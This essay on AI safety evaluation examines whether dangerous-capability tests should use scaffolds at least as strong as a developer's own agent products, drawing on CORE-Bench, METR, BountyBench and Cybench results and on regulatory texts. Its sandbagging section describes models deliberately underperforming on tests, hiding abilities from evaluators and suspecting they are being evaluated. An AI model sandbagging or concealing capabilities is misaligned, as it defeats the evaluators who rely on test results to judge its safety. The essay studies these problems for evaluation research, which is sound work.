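# Objections to using a developer's own products as the standard for capability elicitation

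## Inability claims and why the agent software matters

Before an AI developer releases a powerful new model, it usually tests whether the model can do certain dangerous things, such as break into computer networks or help someone design a biological weapon. If the scores are low, the developer can argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm, even when a user tries to make it do so. This is called an inability argument. It is weak if testers put too little effort into the tests, because the same model can score low or high depending on the prompts, tools and software they give it. Elicitation is the work of bringing out the most a model can do. One proposed minimum, the product floor, requires elicitation to be at least as strong as in the agents the developer sells or uses itself.

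Inability arguments are part of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can use a system safely enough in a particular setting. Safety cases come from older industries such as energy and transport, where safety once meant following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to assess their systems as a whole. With a safety case, reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

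Each safety case has objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope within which it holds. In a sketch of a case for an AI model, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and agent software, and the developer has to write a new case once the gains exceed that allowance. Buhl and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

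### How an inability argument runs

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe, and compares them to reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or someone who does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). *Safety Cases* requires an inability argument to hold without relying on control, even if the developer removed every restriction and published the model for anyone to run.

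Later that year, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) developed the argument in detail for cyberattacks. In simplified form, the template has five steps.

1. **Name a harm.** It consists of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled attacker. Developers should start with the easiest harms, since a model too weak for those is unlikely to manage harder ones.
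2. **Choose proxy tasks.** These are safe stand-ins for the harm. The template has two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a hidden string (the flag) in a vulnerable system. One set covers the discovery of vulnerabilities and the other their exploitation.
3. **Elicit.** Testers give the model the prompts, tools and training it needs to do its best on those tasks.
4. **Compare the score with a threshold.** The threshold comes from people: experiments or expert estimates establish how a non-expert and an apprentice perform without the model.
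5. **Infer.** If the model cannot lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level on the exercises, the developer concludes that the harm is out of reach.

If the third step is weak, a developer can do everything else well and still reach a false conclusion, because a model that has the capability can score low enough to pass the comparison. Goemans and colleagues state this step as a separate claim, C7.x, that the testers brought out the model's capabilities as fully as the harm in question requires. They say the claim can fail through "prosaic" under-elicitation, where the testers do not try hard enough, or through sandbagging, where the model underperforms on purpose.

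Goemans and colleagues think that how hard testers should try depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough for unsophisticated attackers. The most demanding standard is state-of-the-art elicitation, in which testers keep revising the prompts, tools, agent software and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) until the returns diminish. They suggest that testers could keep up with the state of the art by watching public leaderboards and the enhancements people apply to similar deployed models. This is close to the product floor, but they treat deployed agents as a source of information rather than a minimum standard.

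Developers still make inability claims. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on testing and safeguards that accompanies the model, describes a test of harmful influence campaigns. The helpful-only model, a version of the model kept for testing and trained to follow even harmful instructions, stayed well below the capability needed to run an operation autonomously, while the fully trained model refused. The refusal is evidence about how the released model behaves, so only the helpful-only result bears on inability. How much that result shows depends on whether the testers gave the model software fit for running a campaign.

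A developer may also have to give up an inability claim. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in a new model, Astra, after placing earlier models at the lower level of "High". OpenAI explained in a September post about Astra that a model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave up the inability claim because it could not rule out these conditions, even without proof that Astra met either one, which is the right standard when the burden of proof lies with the developer.

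### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

A developer can show that a model has a capability by demonstrating it, but showing that the capability is absent is much harder, as Clymer and colleagues point out, because a model's test performance may not show everything it can do. Let *s* be the score that the testers obtained, *S* the highest score that anyone could get from the same model with realistically available effort, and *T* the danger threshold. Since the testers' own effort was realistically available, *s* ≤ *S*.

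If *s* ≥ *T*, then *S* ≥ *T*, and the model has the capability, at least as far as the proxy tasks measure it. If *s* < *T*, then *S* may lie on either side of the threshold. Inability follows only if the shortfall *S* − *s* is smaller than the distance *T* − *s*. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the model scores 30. If better tools would add 10 points, the inability claim holds, but if they would add 25, it is false. The testers can calculate the distance from their results, but they have to estimate the shortfall, which is the amount of under-elicitation. They can reduce the shortfall by eliciting better, or require a large distance as a safety margin.

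Chance further weakens a failed test as evidence of inability. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has about a 61% chance of failing fifty times in a row (0.99 to the fiftieth power), and an attacker who needs only one success can keep trying. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) contains a related theorem that, for any fixed limit on the number of trials, harmful output can be so rare that finding none is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The theorem concerns harm rates, not capability scores, but a tester looking for a rare success has the same difficulty.

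A model may also deliberately underperform on tests, which is called sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that behavioural tests can set a lower bound on a capability, but can set an upper bound only if the model cooperates. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging hypothetical and judged the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of it. Anthropic has since begun to look for it. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes how another model graded 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that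 they suspected they were being evaluated. Such suspicion makes it harder to assume that a model is cooperating, though it is not itself sandbagging.

Better agent software does not solve the problem of a model concealing its abilities. *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that trying harder to elicit those abilities does not shift the limit on what the evaluator can detect, though changing the evaluator can. A standard such as the product floor addresses a different failure, where the model would have done better if the testers had equipped it better.

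### What a scaffold does

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software called a scaffold turns it into an agent that can act on a computer over many steps. The scaffold consists of the loop that runs the model, the tools it can call, its instructions, its memory and any helper agents.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the flag might sit in a protected file on a small web server. A simple scaffold sends the model a description of the task and instructions for one tool, a command line. The model replies with a command, such as one that lists the files it can see. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then replies with another command, and the process repeats until it submits the flag or reaches its step limit.

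Such a loop can fail for reasons that have little to do with skill at hacking. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Long outputs from the server fill it up, and an early clue may drop out. A wrong guess from the tenth step may also stay in the conversation, and the model may still be pursuing it at the fiftieth.

In the same exercise, a richer scaffold first asks the model for a plan, saves the plan to a file and shows it to the model again at intervals. It also starts helper agents, which are copies of the model with empty context windows. One helper reads the server's source code, another reads its logs, and each returns a short report, so the main agent never has to read the raw material. When the conversation nears the limit of the context window, the scaffold has the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary.

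OpenAI calls its version of this last technique compaction. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, published in November 2025, the company trained that coding model to use compaction to work across several context windows, over millions of tokens (fragments of words) in a single task. The boundary between model and scaffold is therefore less clear than the definitions suggest. If a tester runs such a model in the simple loop, it won't use a technique that its developer trained it to use.

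If the same model finds the flag only in the richer scaffold, its failure in the simple loop was under-elicitation. How often this happens, and how much scores change, depends on the task. Clymer and colleagues credit advances of this kind, including chain-of-thought (having a model reason in steps before it answers), with substantial gains in what models can do. They also expect that a red team (testers playing the attacker) will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task.

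Testers run capability tests on a model in an evaluation scaffold, which may be as plain as the simple loop. A product agent is an agent that a developer sells or uses in its own work, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Product agents often come with safeguards, which stop a deployed model from helping with harm. These safeguards are trained refusals, instructions, access limits, and classifiers (programs that screen requests or answers).

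The same model can be released with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Help Net Security reports that when Fable's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. An inability argument must hold without any safeguards, so it has to be about the underlying model.

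### Floor, ceiling and yardstick

A standard for elicitation can do three different jobs, and a standard that suits one of them may be useless for another.

As a floor, the standard sets the minimum that testers must do. A developer that falls short of it cannot infer inability from a low score. Meeting it removes one reason for doubt, but the developer must still argue that *S* lies below *T*.

Treated as a ceiling, a test score supports the much stronger claim that no realistic attacker will get more out of the model than the testers did, so the score bounds the risk. Clymer and colleagues aim for this by requiring a red team that is "sufficiently competitive" with bad actors. One approach is to use a bounding adversary, a test team or model at least as capable as the attacker it stands in for.

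Testers can use a scaffold to compare models fairly, whether the models come from different developers or are successive versions from the same one. The scaffold has to be the same for every model, but it does not have to be strong. A plain loop is enough even if it under-elicits all of them, as long as it does so about equally. This condition can fail, because a model trained to use compaction may lose more in a loop without it than a model that never learned the technique.

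The product floor sets only a minimum for elicitation. If a government's hackers can build a better scaffold than Claude Code, then Claude Code doesn't provide the strongest possible elicitation, but it may still be a reasonable minimum. If scores obtained with Claude Code and Codex can't be compared because the two products differ so much, they are a poor standard for comparison, but this doesn't count against using them as a minimum. An objection to the floor itself has to show that a test can be adequate with weaker elicitation than the developer's own products provide, or that the requirement does more harm than good.

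## The product standard and the case for it

A rule that elicitation must be "at least as strong as the developer's own products" has three readings, and a developer can satisfy one of them while failing the other two.

- On the identity version, testers run the capability tests in the product agent itself. They may add other scaffolds.
- On the component version, testers may build their own scaffold if it has what the product has: equivalent tools, context handling, helper agents and token budget (the amount of text the agent may process on one task).
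- On the performance version, testers may use any scaffold in which the model scores at least as high as it does in the product agent.

Suppose a developer sells an agent that solves 40% of a set of hacking exercises when it can use up to 10 million tokens on each. The developer could run its safety tests in any of the arrangements below. Their scores are invented.

| Test arrangement | Score | Identity | Components | Performance |
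|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product agent, limited to 1 million tokens per exercise | 28% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A copy with the same tools, context handling, helper agents and budget, but instructions written for an older model | 31% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| A security scaffold with specialised tools and no helper agents | 46% | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The identity version has a loophole, since a developer can run its product on a tight budget or with weak settings. Requiring the strongest settings that customers can choose could close it. Reviewers can check the component version against a list, but a list does not show how well a scaffold suits a particular model. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to use compaction, so a tester's own summariser might count as equivalent context handling and still work less well with that model.

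The performance version compares the results themselves, so someone has to run the product agent on at least a sample of the dangerous tasks, with enough attempts to tell a real gap from luck. If scores are near 50%, testers need roughly 390 independent attempts in each scaffold for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. Most sets of hacking exercises are much smaller than that, so testers would have to repeat exercises or accept a rougher comparison.

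Agents that a developer uses only internally also count as product agents, and for some dangers they matter more than anything it sells. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets a "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Researchers would get this help through the company's internal agents, so a test in a weaker scaffold could fail to show that a model has reached the threshold.

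The reason for counting internal agents is less direct for harms that outsiders might cause, because outsiders can't use those agents. But the agents' scores still show how much a skilled team has already got out of the model, and the developer may later sell the same software.

### The argument for the floor

The case for the floor has four premises.

1. The developer already has the product agent, so testers do not need to invent a better scaffold in order to use one.
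2. Ordinary users have the same software from the day the developer releases it.
3. A low score in a weaker scaffold does not limit what the model can do in the product agent.
4. An inability argument has to cover at least what ordinary users could do.

A low score in a weaker scaffold therefore cannot establish inability by itself. As before, *T* is the danger threshold and *S* is the highest score anyone could get with realistically available effort. Let *p* be the model's score in the product agent. The product is realistically available, so *p* ≤ *S*. Inability means *S* < *T*, so it requires *p* < *T*. Testers who have only the score *s* from a weaker scaffold know that *s* ≤ *p*, but not whether *p* < *T*.

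This reasoning most directly supports the performance version, because its premises concern what the model achieves, not which software produced the result. It also allows a developer to keep its weaker scaffold if it has other good evidence that *p* < *T*. For example, the developer might run both scaffolds on a sample of tasks, find that the product adds about 8 points, and claim inability only when the test score is much more than 8 points below the threshold. But it would still have to run the product to get that estimate. Without such an estimate, keeping the weaker scaffold is safe only for models so weak that no plausible scaffold could lift them over the threshold.

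The second premise needs a qualification. Customers get the product agent with its safeguards on, and these may stop many harmful uses. But Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold without safeguards, so a developer who relies on them is making a different argument for safety.

The third premise is true as a matter of logic, but it would matter little if scaffolds rarely changed scores by much. The size of their effect has to be measured by experiment.

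### The CORE-Bench scores

One well-documented case is CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard*, the agent receives only a paper's code. It has to install the necessary software, run the code, and use the output and figures to answer questions about the results.

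The leaderboard's team had built a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, in which it could compare different models on equal terms. In late 2025 the team tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent and published a score of 42%. About a week later the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the same model did far better in a scaffold that used Claude Code. The team spent three days checking his result and reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the model scored 78%.

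The team then corrected the grading, which raised the figure to 95%. When building the benchmark, the team had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval around the results. If all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected valid interpretations. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks as correct and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

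Only the rise from 42% to 78% reflects the change of scaffold. The further rise to 95% came from grading the Claude Code run by hand, so comparing 95% with the uncorrected 42% would exaggerate the scaffold's effect. The grading errors are a separate concern for anyone claiming that a model lacks a capability, because a faulty grader can hide the capability even when testers use the best scaffold available, and meeting the product floor would not reveal the error.

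The team also compared three older Claude models in both scaffolds. The table gives the scores before hand grading. The scores in the Claude Code column match those on Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code* page, which lists the runs in that agent.

| Model | Release | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
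| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |

The gain seems to depend heavily on the model, but the smaller differences may be chance. The percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, so each task is worth 2.2 points, and each figure comes from a single run. Treating the runs as independent gives each difference a standard error of about 10 points. The gain for Opus 4.5 is more than three times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but the loss of four tasks for Opus 4.1 could easily be.

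The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the scaffold. The CORE-Agent scores for the two Sonnet models come from runs at a "high" reasoning setting, but the Opus 4.1 score does not, and the leaderboard gives no setting for the Claude Code runs. Some of the differences in score may therefore reflect how much reasoning the model could do.

Even so, the scores show how a weak scaffold can mislead testers. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.1 (42% against 51%), so testers using only that scaffold would have concluded that the newer model was no better at this work. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.1. If the task had been dangerous and the threshold had been 60%, the CORE-Agent score would have supported an inability claim that any Claude Code customer could have refuted.

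The performance and identity versions of the floor also give different results in this case. Under the performance version, CORE-Agent was an adequate scaffold for Opus 4.1 but not for Opus 4.5, although the scaffold itself had not become worse. A developer that has checked its evaluation scaffold against its product with one model therefore has to check again with the next. Under the identity version, CORE-Agent was inadequate for both models, even though it scored higher than the product with Opus 4.1.

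The leaderboard team does not know why the gap was so large. It suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models for Claude Code. Another possibility is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. If the tuning explanation is right, testers could copy every component of Claude Code and still lose part of the gain through small differences in how their copy presents tools or instructions. If the instructions caused the gap, testers could have recovered much of the gain by rewriting them, without using Claude Code at all. Sonnet 4 also did better in Claude Code, although it came before the 4.5 series, so the results from older models do not show which explanation is right.

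CORE-Bench is good evidence that a scaffold can nearly double a model's score, and that competent evaluators can miss this. It is weaker evidence about how much a scaffold would raise scores in a test of dangerous capabilities. Reproducing a paper mostly means installing packages and running code, which is the sort of work Claude Code is designed for. It might help less with planning an attack on a hospital network or designing a pathogen.

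### Existing rules and requests

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines in 2024 that come close to the product floor without mentioning products. METR tells testers to give the model the best available scaffold and tools. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in steps, use a command line, and manage tasks too long for its context window. METR supplied some basic agents but expected laboratories to have "significantly better agents" that browsed and managed context better and used more computation to choose each action.

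METR's guidelines require a tester with several versions of a scaffold to use the one that performs best. If the developer's scaffolds include its product agents, this rule implies the performance version of the floor, because its best scaffold performs at least as well as its best product. The guidelines also ask testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that they do not expect another team to improve on it significantly. Carlini's result would have shown such a declaration about Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench to be wrong within about a week. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method.

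Two years later, in April 2026, the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticised METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. One complaint was that METR had underestimated the best available systems since Claude Code and Codex appeared in May 2025, because it used its own scaffold, which the post called "almost certainly worse" than those products. The post conceded that METR might want to compare models in a common scaffold, but asked it to test them in product agents as well.

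The complaint was mistaken, because METR had already tested Claude Code and Codex and found no significant difference, as the post now acknowledges in a correction. The request was reasonable, but a product's reputation among programmers turned out to be a poor guide to its score on a particular set of tasks. This is another reason to prefer the performance version, which requires measuring the gap.

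The CORE-Bench team asked only that AI companies disclose the scaffold behind each evaluation result, which most published results omit. Disclosure would not make a weak test stronger, but without it outsiders can't tell whether a developer has met the minimum under any version of the product standard.

OpenAI addresses scaffolds mainly as a source of uncertainty. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, acknowledges that better scaffolds and elicitation techniques may bring out more capability than a test did. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test result as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use, and applies safety margins. Its *Preparedness Framework* contains a similar sentence. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that tests do give a lower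 bound but that their purpose is to give an upper one.

The critic is right about inability arguments, which need an upper bound. OpenAI's wording accurately describes what a test score can prove, but it sets no minimum for the scaffold, and a lower bound of 42% is much less useful than one of 78%. The *Preparedness Framework* does state a stronger aim of measuring "the full extent of model capabilities" before deployment. A test score well below what the same model achieves in Codex would not meet that aim. An evaluator could derive the product floor from this, though the passage does not mention products.

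The closest existing rule is in the European Union, where the AI Act places special duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models and a voluntary code offers them a way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Appendix 3.2 of that chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in English, requires state-of-the-art elicitation. At a minimum, signatories must match both the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk and the context in which they expect the model to be used, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

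To determine the expected use context, a signatory must look at the AI systems that it or others plan or are considering for the model. It must also look at systems already built on similar models, if it knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. In this respect the rule is wider than the product floor, because it covers unreleased products and those of other companies. Internal agents also seem to count, since the chapter's glossary defines use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors". The European Commission has listed this part of Appendix 3.2 among the provisions that deal with a model's use in agents.

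The rule is looser in other respects. The Code mentions equivalent scaffolding only as an example of how to match the context, and the words "and/or" may allow a signatory to match the tools alone. The Code does not define "equivalent", so a signatory could argue for either the component or the performance version. It does not support the identity version, because a scaffold can be equivalent to a product without being that product. Signatories must follow Appendix 3 only in the full assessment they carry out before release and repeat in certain circumstances, not in the lighter tests they run during development. A recital also permits less advanced methods when they can conclusively rule out a risk, which resembles the exception for very weak models.

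The Code is voluntary but has some legal force. The European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start using fines to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and it monitors signatories by checking whether they adhere to the Code. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to its stated objectives (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy of the full text). The AI Office, the Commission body in charge, can request detailed descriptions of a signatory's tests, but the public may get only a summary.

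Outsiders checking whether a developer has matched its own products therefore depend largely on what it chooses to publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) attempted this check by comparing eight developers' reported methods with Appendix 3.2. It records details such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and success counted over five attempts. These are useful facts about effort, but readers would also need the model's score in the product agent to know whether that effort was enough.

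## Product agents are built for ordinary work

Claude Code and Codex are programming tools, so a tester may doubt that they are suitable for testing whether a model can attack a power grid or design a pathogen. The objection is that developers tune product agents for software work with a user present to answer questions and correct mistakes, whereas in a dangerous-capability test the agent works alone for a long time, often on something other than ordinary software. A scaffold that is good at the first kind of work may be poor at the second, so testers who rely on the product could meet the standard and still under-elicit the model.

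Product agents were originally built for ordinary work, but that description is going out of date. Codex can run without asking a user to approve each action, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for very long tasks. Whether strength at ordinary work carries over to capability evaluations is an empirical question, and the cleanest test is to run the same model on the same tasks in a product agent and in another scaffold.

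### Working without a user

In February 2026, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with the same model in Triframe. It did so because critics suspected that its own scaffolds were lowering its estimates of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs.

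ReAct is a plain loop in which the model takes one action at a time. In Triframe, an adviser agent suggests a strategy, several actor agents propose actions, several rater agents compare the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start helper agents to search through code or plan its next steps. Both products have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and each developer optimised its product for its own models.

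METR gave each model the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. It made small changes to the products, adding messages showing the agent's remaining tokens and retrying requests that timed out. It then read transcripts from tasks where a product had done much worse than METR's own scaffold, and rescored some runs where the scoring code had rejected a correct answer because of a stray space or line break. It also checked all the runs for cheating.

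METR used bootstrap samples, which imitate repeating the experiment with a different set of tasks, to judge whether the remaining differences might be luck. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. A computer draws one at random, puts it back, and draws again until it has drawn 100 times. Some tasks turn up more than once, and about 37 don't turn up at all. The computer calculates both scaffolds' time horizons from the tasks it drew, notes which is longer, and repeats the procedure many times. If one scaffold has the longer time horizon in nearly every sample, its lead doesn't depend on a few tasks that happened to favor it.

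Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is roughly even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. That leans towards Triframe, but a difference is usually considered significant only if one side wins at least 97.5% of the samples. Earlier, less thorough checks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major gains from the products either.

These percentages measure confidence about which scaffold is ahead, not the size of the lead. METR concludes only that the products do not make a huge difference, and the data support no stronger claim. METR could have missed a moderate gap in either direction. Its preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so METR compared each product with whichever of its own scaffolds suited the model better. A laboratory that used one scaffold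 for every model might have found that a product beat it.

The transcripts show some of what went wrong. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report to a nonexistent user, offering to do more work. METR suspects that the lack of dialogue put the model in unfamiliar conditions. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck too rigidly to a plan. In one run it wrote a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Another task limited how many times the agent could query a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in a script that did not print the results, so it learned nothing from them.

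Only the model's reports to an absent user clearly come from the product's conversational design. Claude Code's to-do lists may have encouraged the model to stick to its plan, as METR hints. The wasted queries look like careless mistakes, and METR gives no count of similar ones in ReAct or Triframe, so the scaffold may have had little to do with them.

METR lists several reasons for caution. Claude Code's score was still rising as it neared the end of its token budget, so METR reran it with 32 million tokens, which barely changed the time horizon. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for use in Codex, might get more out of that product than GPT-5 did. METR doubts it would more than double the time horizon, though even a doubling would be serious under-elicitation for a safety test. METR also calls its versions of the products "rough around the edges" and thinks extra instructions not to give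 up early might improve them moderately.

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the experiment is a good test of whether product agents perform worse when working alone, but a poor test of whether they perform worse outside their usual field. It would also be less informative with today's models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the set has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do, and scaffolds can't differ much on tasks that a model nearly always completes.

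The objection overlooks that the case for the product floor rests on ordinary users, who would be there to guide the agent. The non-expert attacker in the template by Goemans and colleagues could accept Codex's offer of further work, or tell Claude Code to drop a bad plan. A non-expert might also give bad advice, so the net effect is uncertain, but an unattended run may well understate what someone could achieve with the product. A low score from a product agent working alone is therefore suspect, but that doesn't justify testing the model in a weaker setup.

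### Finding, exploiting and repairing flaws

Hacking is the dangerous field with the most evidence, and the early results gave the objection some support. For *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected 40 flaws from 25 real software systems. Each flaw had earned a bug hunter between $10 and $30,485. They set three tasks for each one. In detection, the agent had to find a flaw without any information about it and write an attack to prove it was real. In exploitation, the agent had a report describing the flaw and only had to write the attack. In repair, it had to fix the flaw without breaking the rest of the software.

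Two of the models ran in both a product agent and a custom scaffold. The scaffold is a simple loop in which the model writes its reflections and plan, then issues one shell command at a time. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task.

| Model | Scaffold | Detection | Exploitation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Custom | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
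| o3 | Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3 | Custom | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Both products were much better at repair. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their tools for reading and editing files. Codex, for example, has a tool that checks whether a patch is valid before applying it and reports any problems. Agents in the custom scaffold had to edit files with shell commands, and one, running GPT-4.1, spent many steps failing to apply its own patch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such tools are of little use for writing attacks and may add needless complexity. This illustrates the objection, since the developers built their products to change code and the products did best at that task.

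The exploitation scores are weaker evidence for this objection than they seem. The custom scaffold beat Claude Code by 10 points, but Codex beat the custom scaffold by the same amount. With 40 flaws, 10 points is four tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gaps in repair are 11 tasks for Claude and 22 for o3, which are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The conditions were also unequal. Zhang and colleagues limited the custom agents to 50 calls to the model, with at most 8,192 tokens of input and output, and set no such limits for the products. This makes Claude's result in the custom scaffold more impressive, and it may explain why o3 did worse there. But the custom agent used Claude's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before answering, while Zhang and colleagues describe the model in Claude Code simply as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They credit that mode with much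 of the custom agent's success, because it led the model to test its attacks. The model had tested 20 of the 27 successful attacks before submitting them. One test failed because the account it was using could only view data, so the model rewrote the attack to avoid creating any. If Claude Code ran without the thinking mode, the comparison is weak evidence about the scaffolds. Codex also refused some tasks on safety grounds, which lowered its scores.

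Detection is the task closest to what people fear from a capable model, since an attacker rarely has a report describing an unknown flaw. The products did no worse than the custom scaffold on this task. Claude found two flaws with either scaffold, while o3 found five with Codex and none with the custom scaffold. All these results date from the first half of 2025, when both products were new.

The results in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, May 2026) are rather different. The researchers ran a single model, alias2-mini, on 33 capture-the-flag exercises from the Cybench benchmark, changing only the scaffold. Claude Code and Codex each solved 15, while two scaffolds made for security work, GCAI and CAI, solved 10 and 7. Both products solved every exercise that GCAI solved. GCAI should have had an advantage, because a language model had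 rewritten it repeatedly and kept only the versions that scored better on Cybench exercises.

Mistral Vibe, Mistral AI's coding agent, also solved only 10. Evidently, a scaffold built as a coding product is not necessarily good at these exercises.

The products were also at a disadvantage because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had tuned its scaffold for alias2-mini. *kw-bench* (2026) describes problems that can arise when a developer's scaffold runs another company's model. Claude Code gave the model PDF files as images, on the assumption that it could see as well as Claude does, and kept every image in the conversation. The model could not call Codex's editing and search tools because of their format. In the *kw-bench* comparison, Claude Code put 6.78 million characters of tool output back into the conversation, compared with 291,000 for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that works with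 many models.

The Cybench result has weaknesses. Every scaffold had the same time limit for each exercise, but CAI also had to stop after 100 turns or $10 of spending. The whole set cost $727 in CAI and $5,122 in Claude Code, so some of the gap may reflect how long each agent kept trying. Each scaffold had only one run per exercise. An appendix table also lists quite different totals: 18 for Claude Code, 20 for Codex, 17 for GCAI and 19 for CAI. These may be left over from an earlier round, before the experimenters stopped agents from finding flags in stray files. The exercise-by-exercise results match the lower totals in the main result, but on the appendix totals neither kind of scaffold would have a clear lead.

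Most of the study's authors work for Alias Robotics, the company behind alias2-mini, CAI and GCAI. They have no commercial interest in a win for Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, which makes the ranking more credible. But they also present a system that combines several scaffolds, and modest scores for each scaffold alone help their case for it. They chose a mid-capability model because a stronger one would solve most of the easier exercises in any scaffold and hide the differences. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that stronger models might depend less on the scaffold, so their result does not settle how much the scaffold matters for the models that developers now test.

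More recent evidence comes from attacks on the kernel, the core of an operating system. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) compares Claude Code with OpenCode, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same instructions and the same limit on calls. Over 70 matched attempts, Claude Code succeeded 31 times and OpenCode 20. Only Claude Code succeeded in 17 cases, and only OpenCode in 6. If the two were equally likely to succeed, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. Nearly all of the gap came from Linux, and OpenCode led six to five on one set of Windows tasks.

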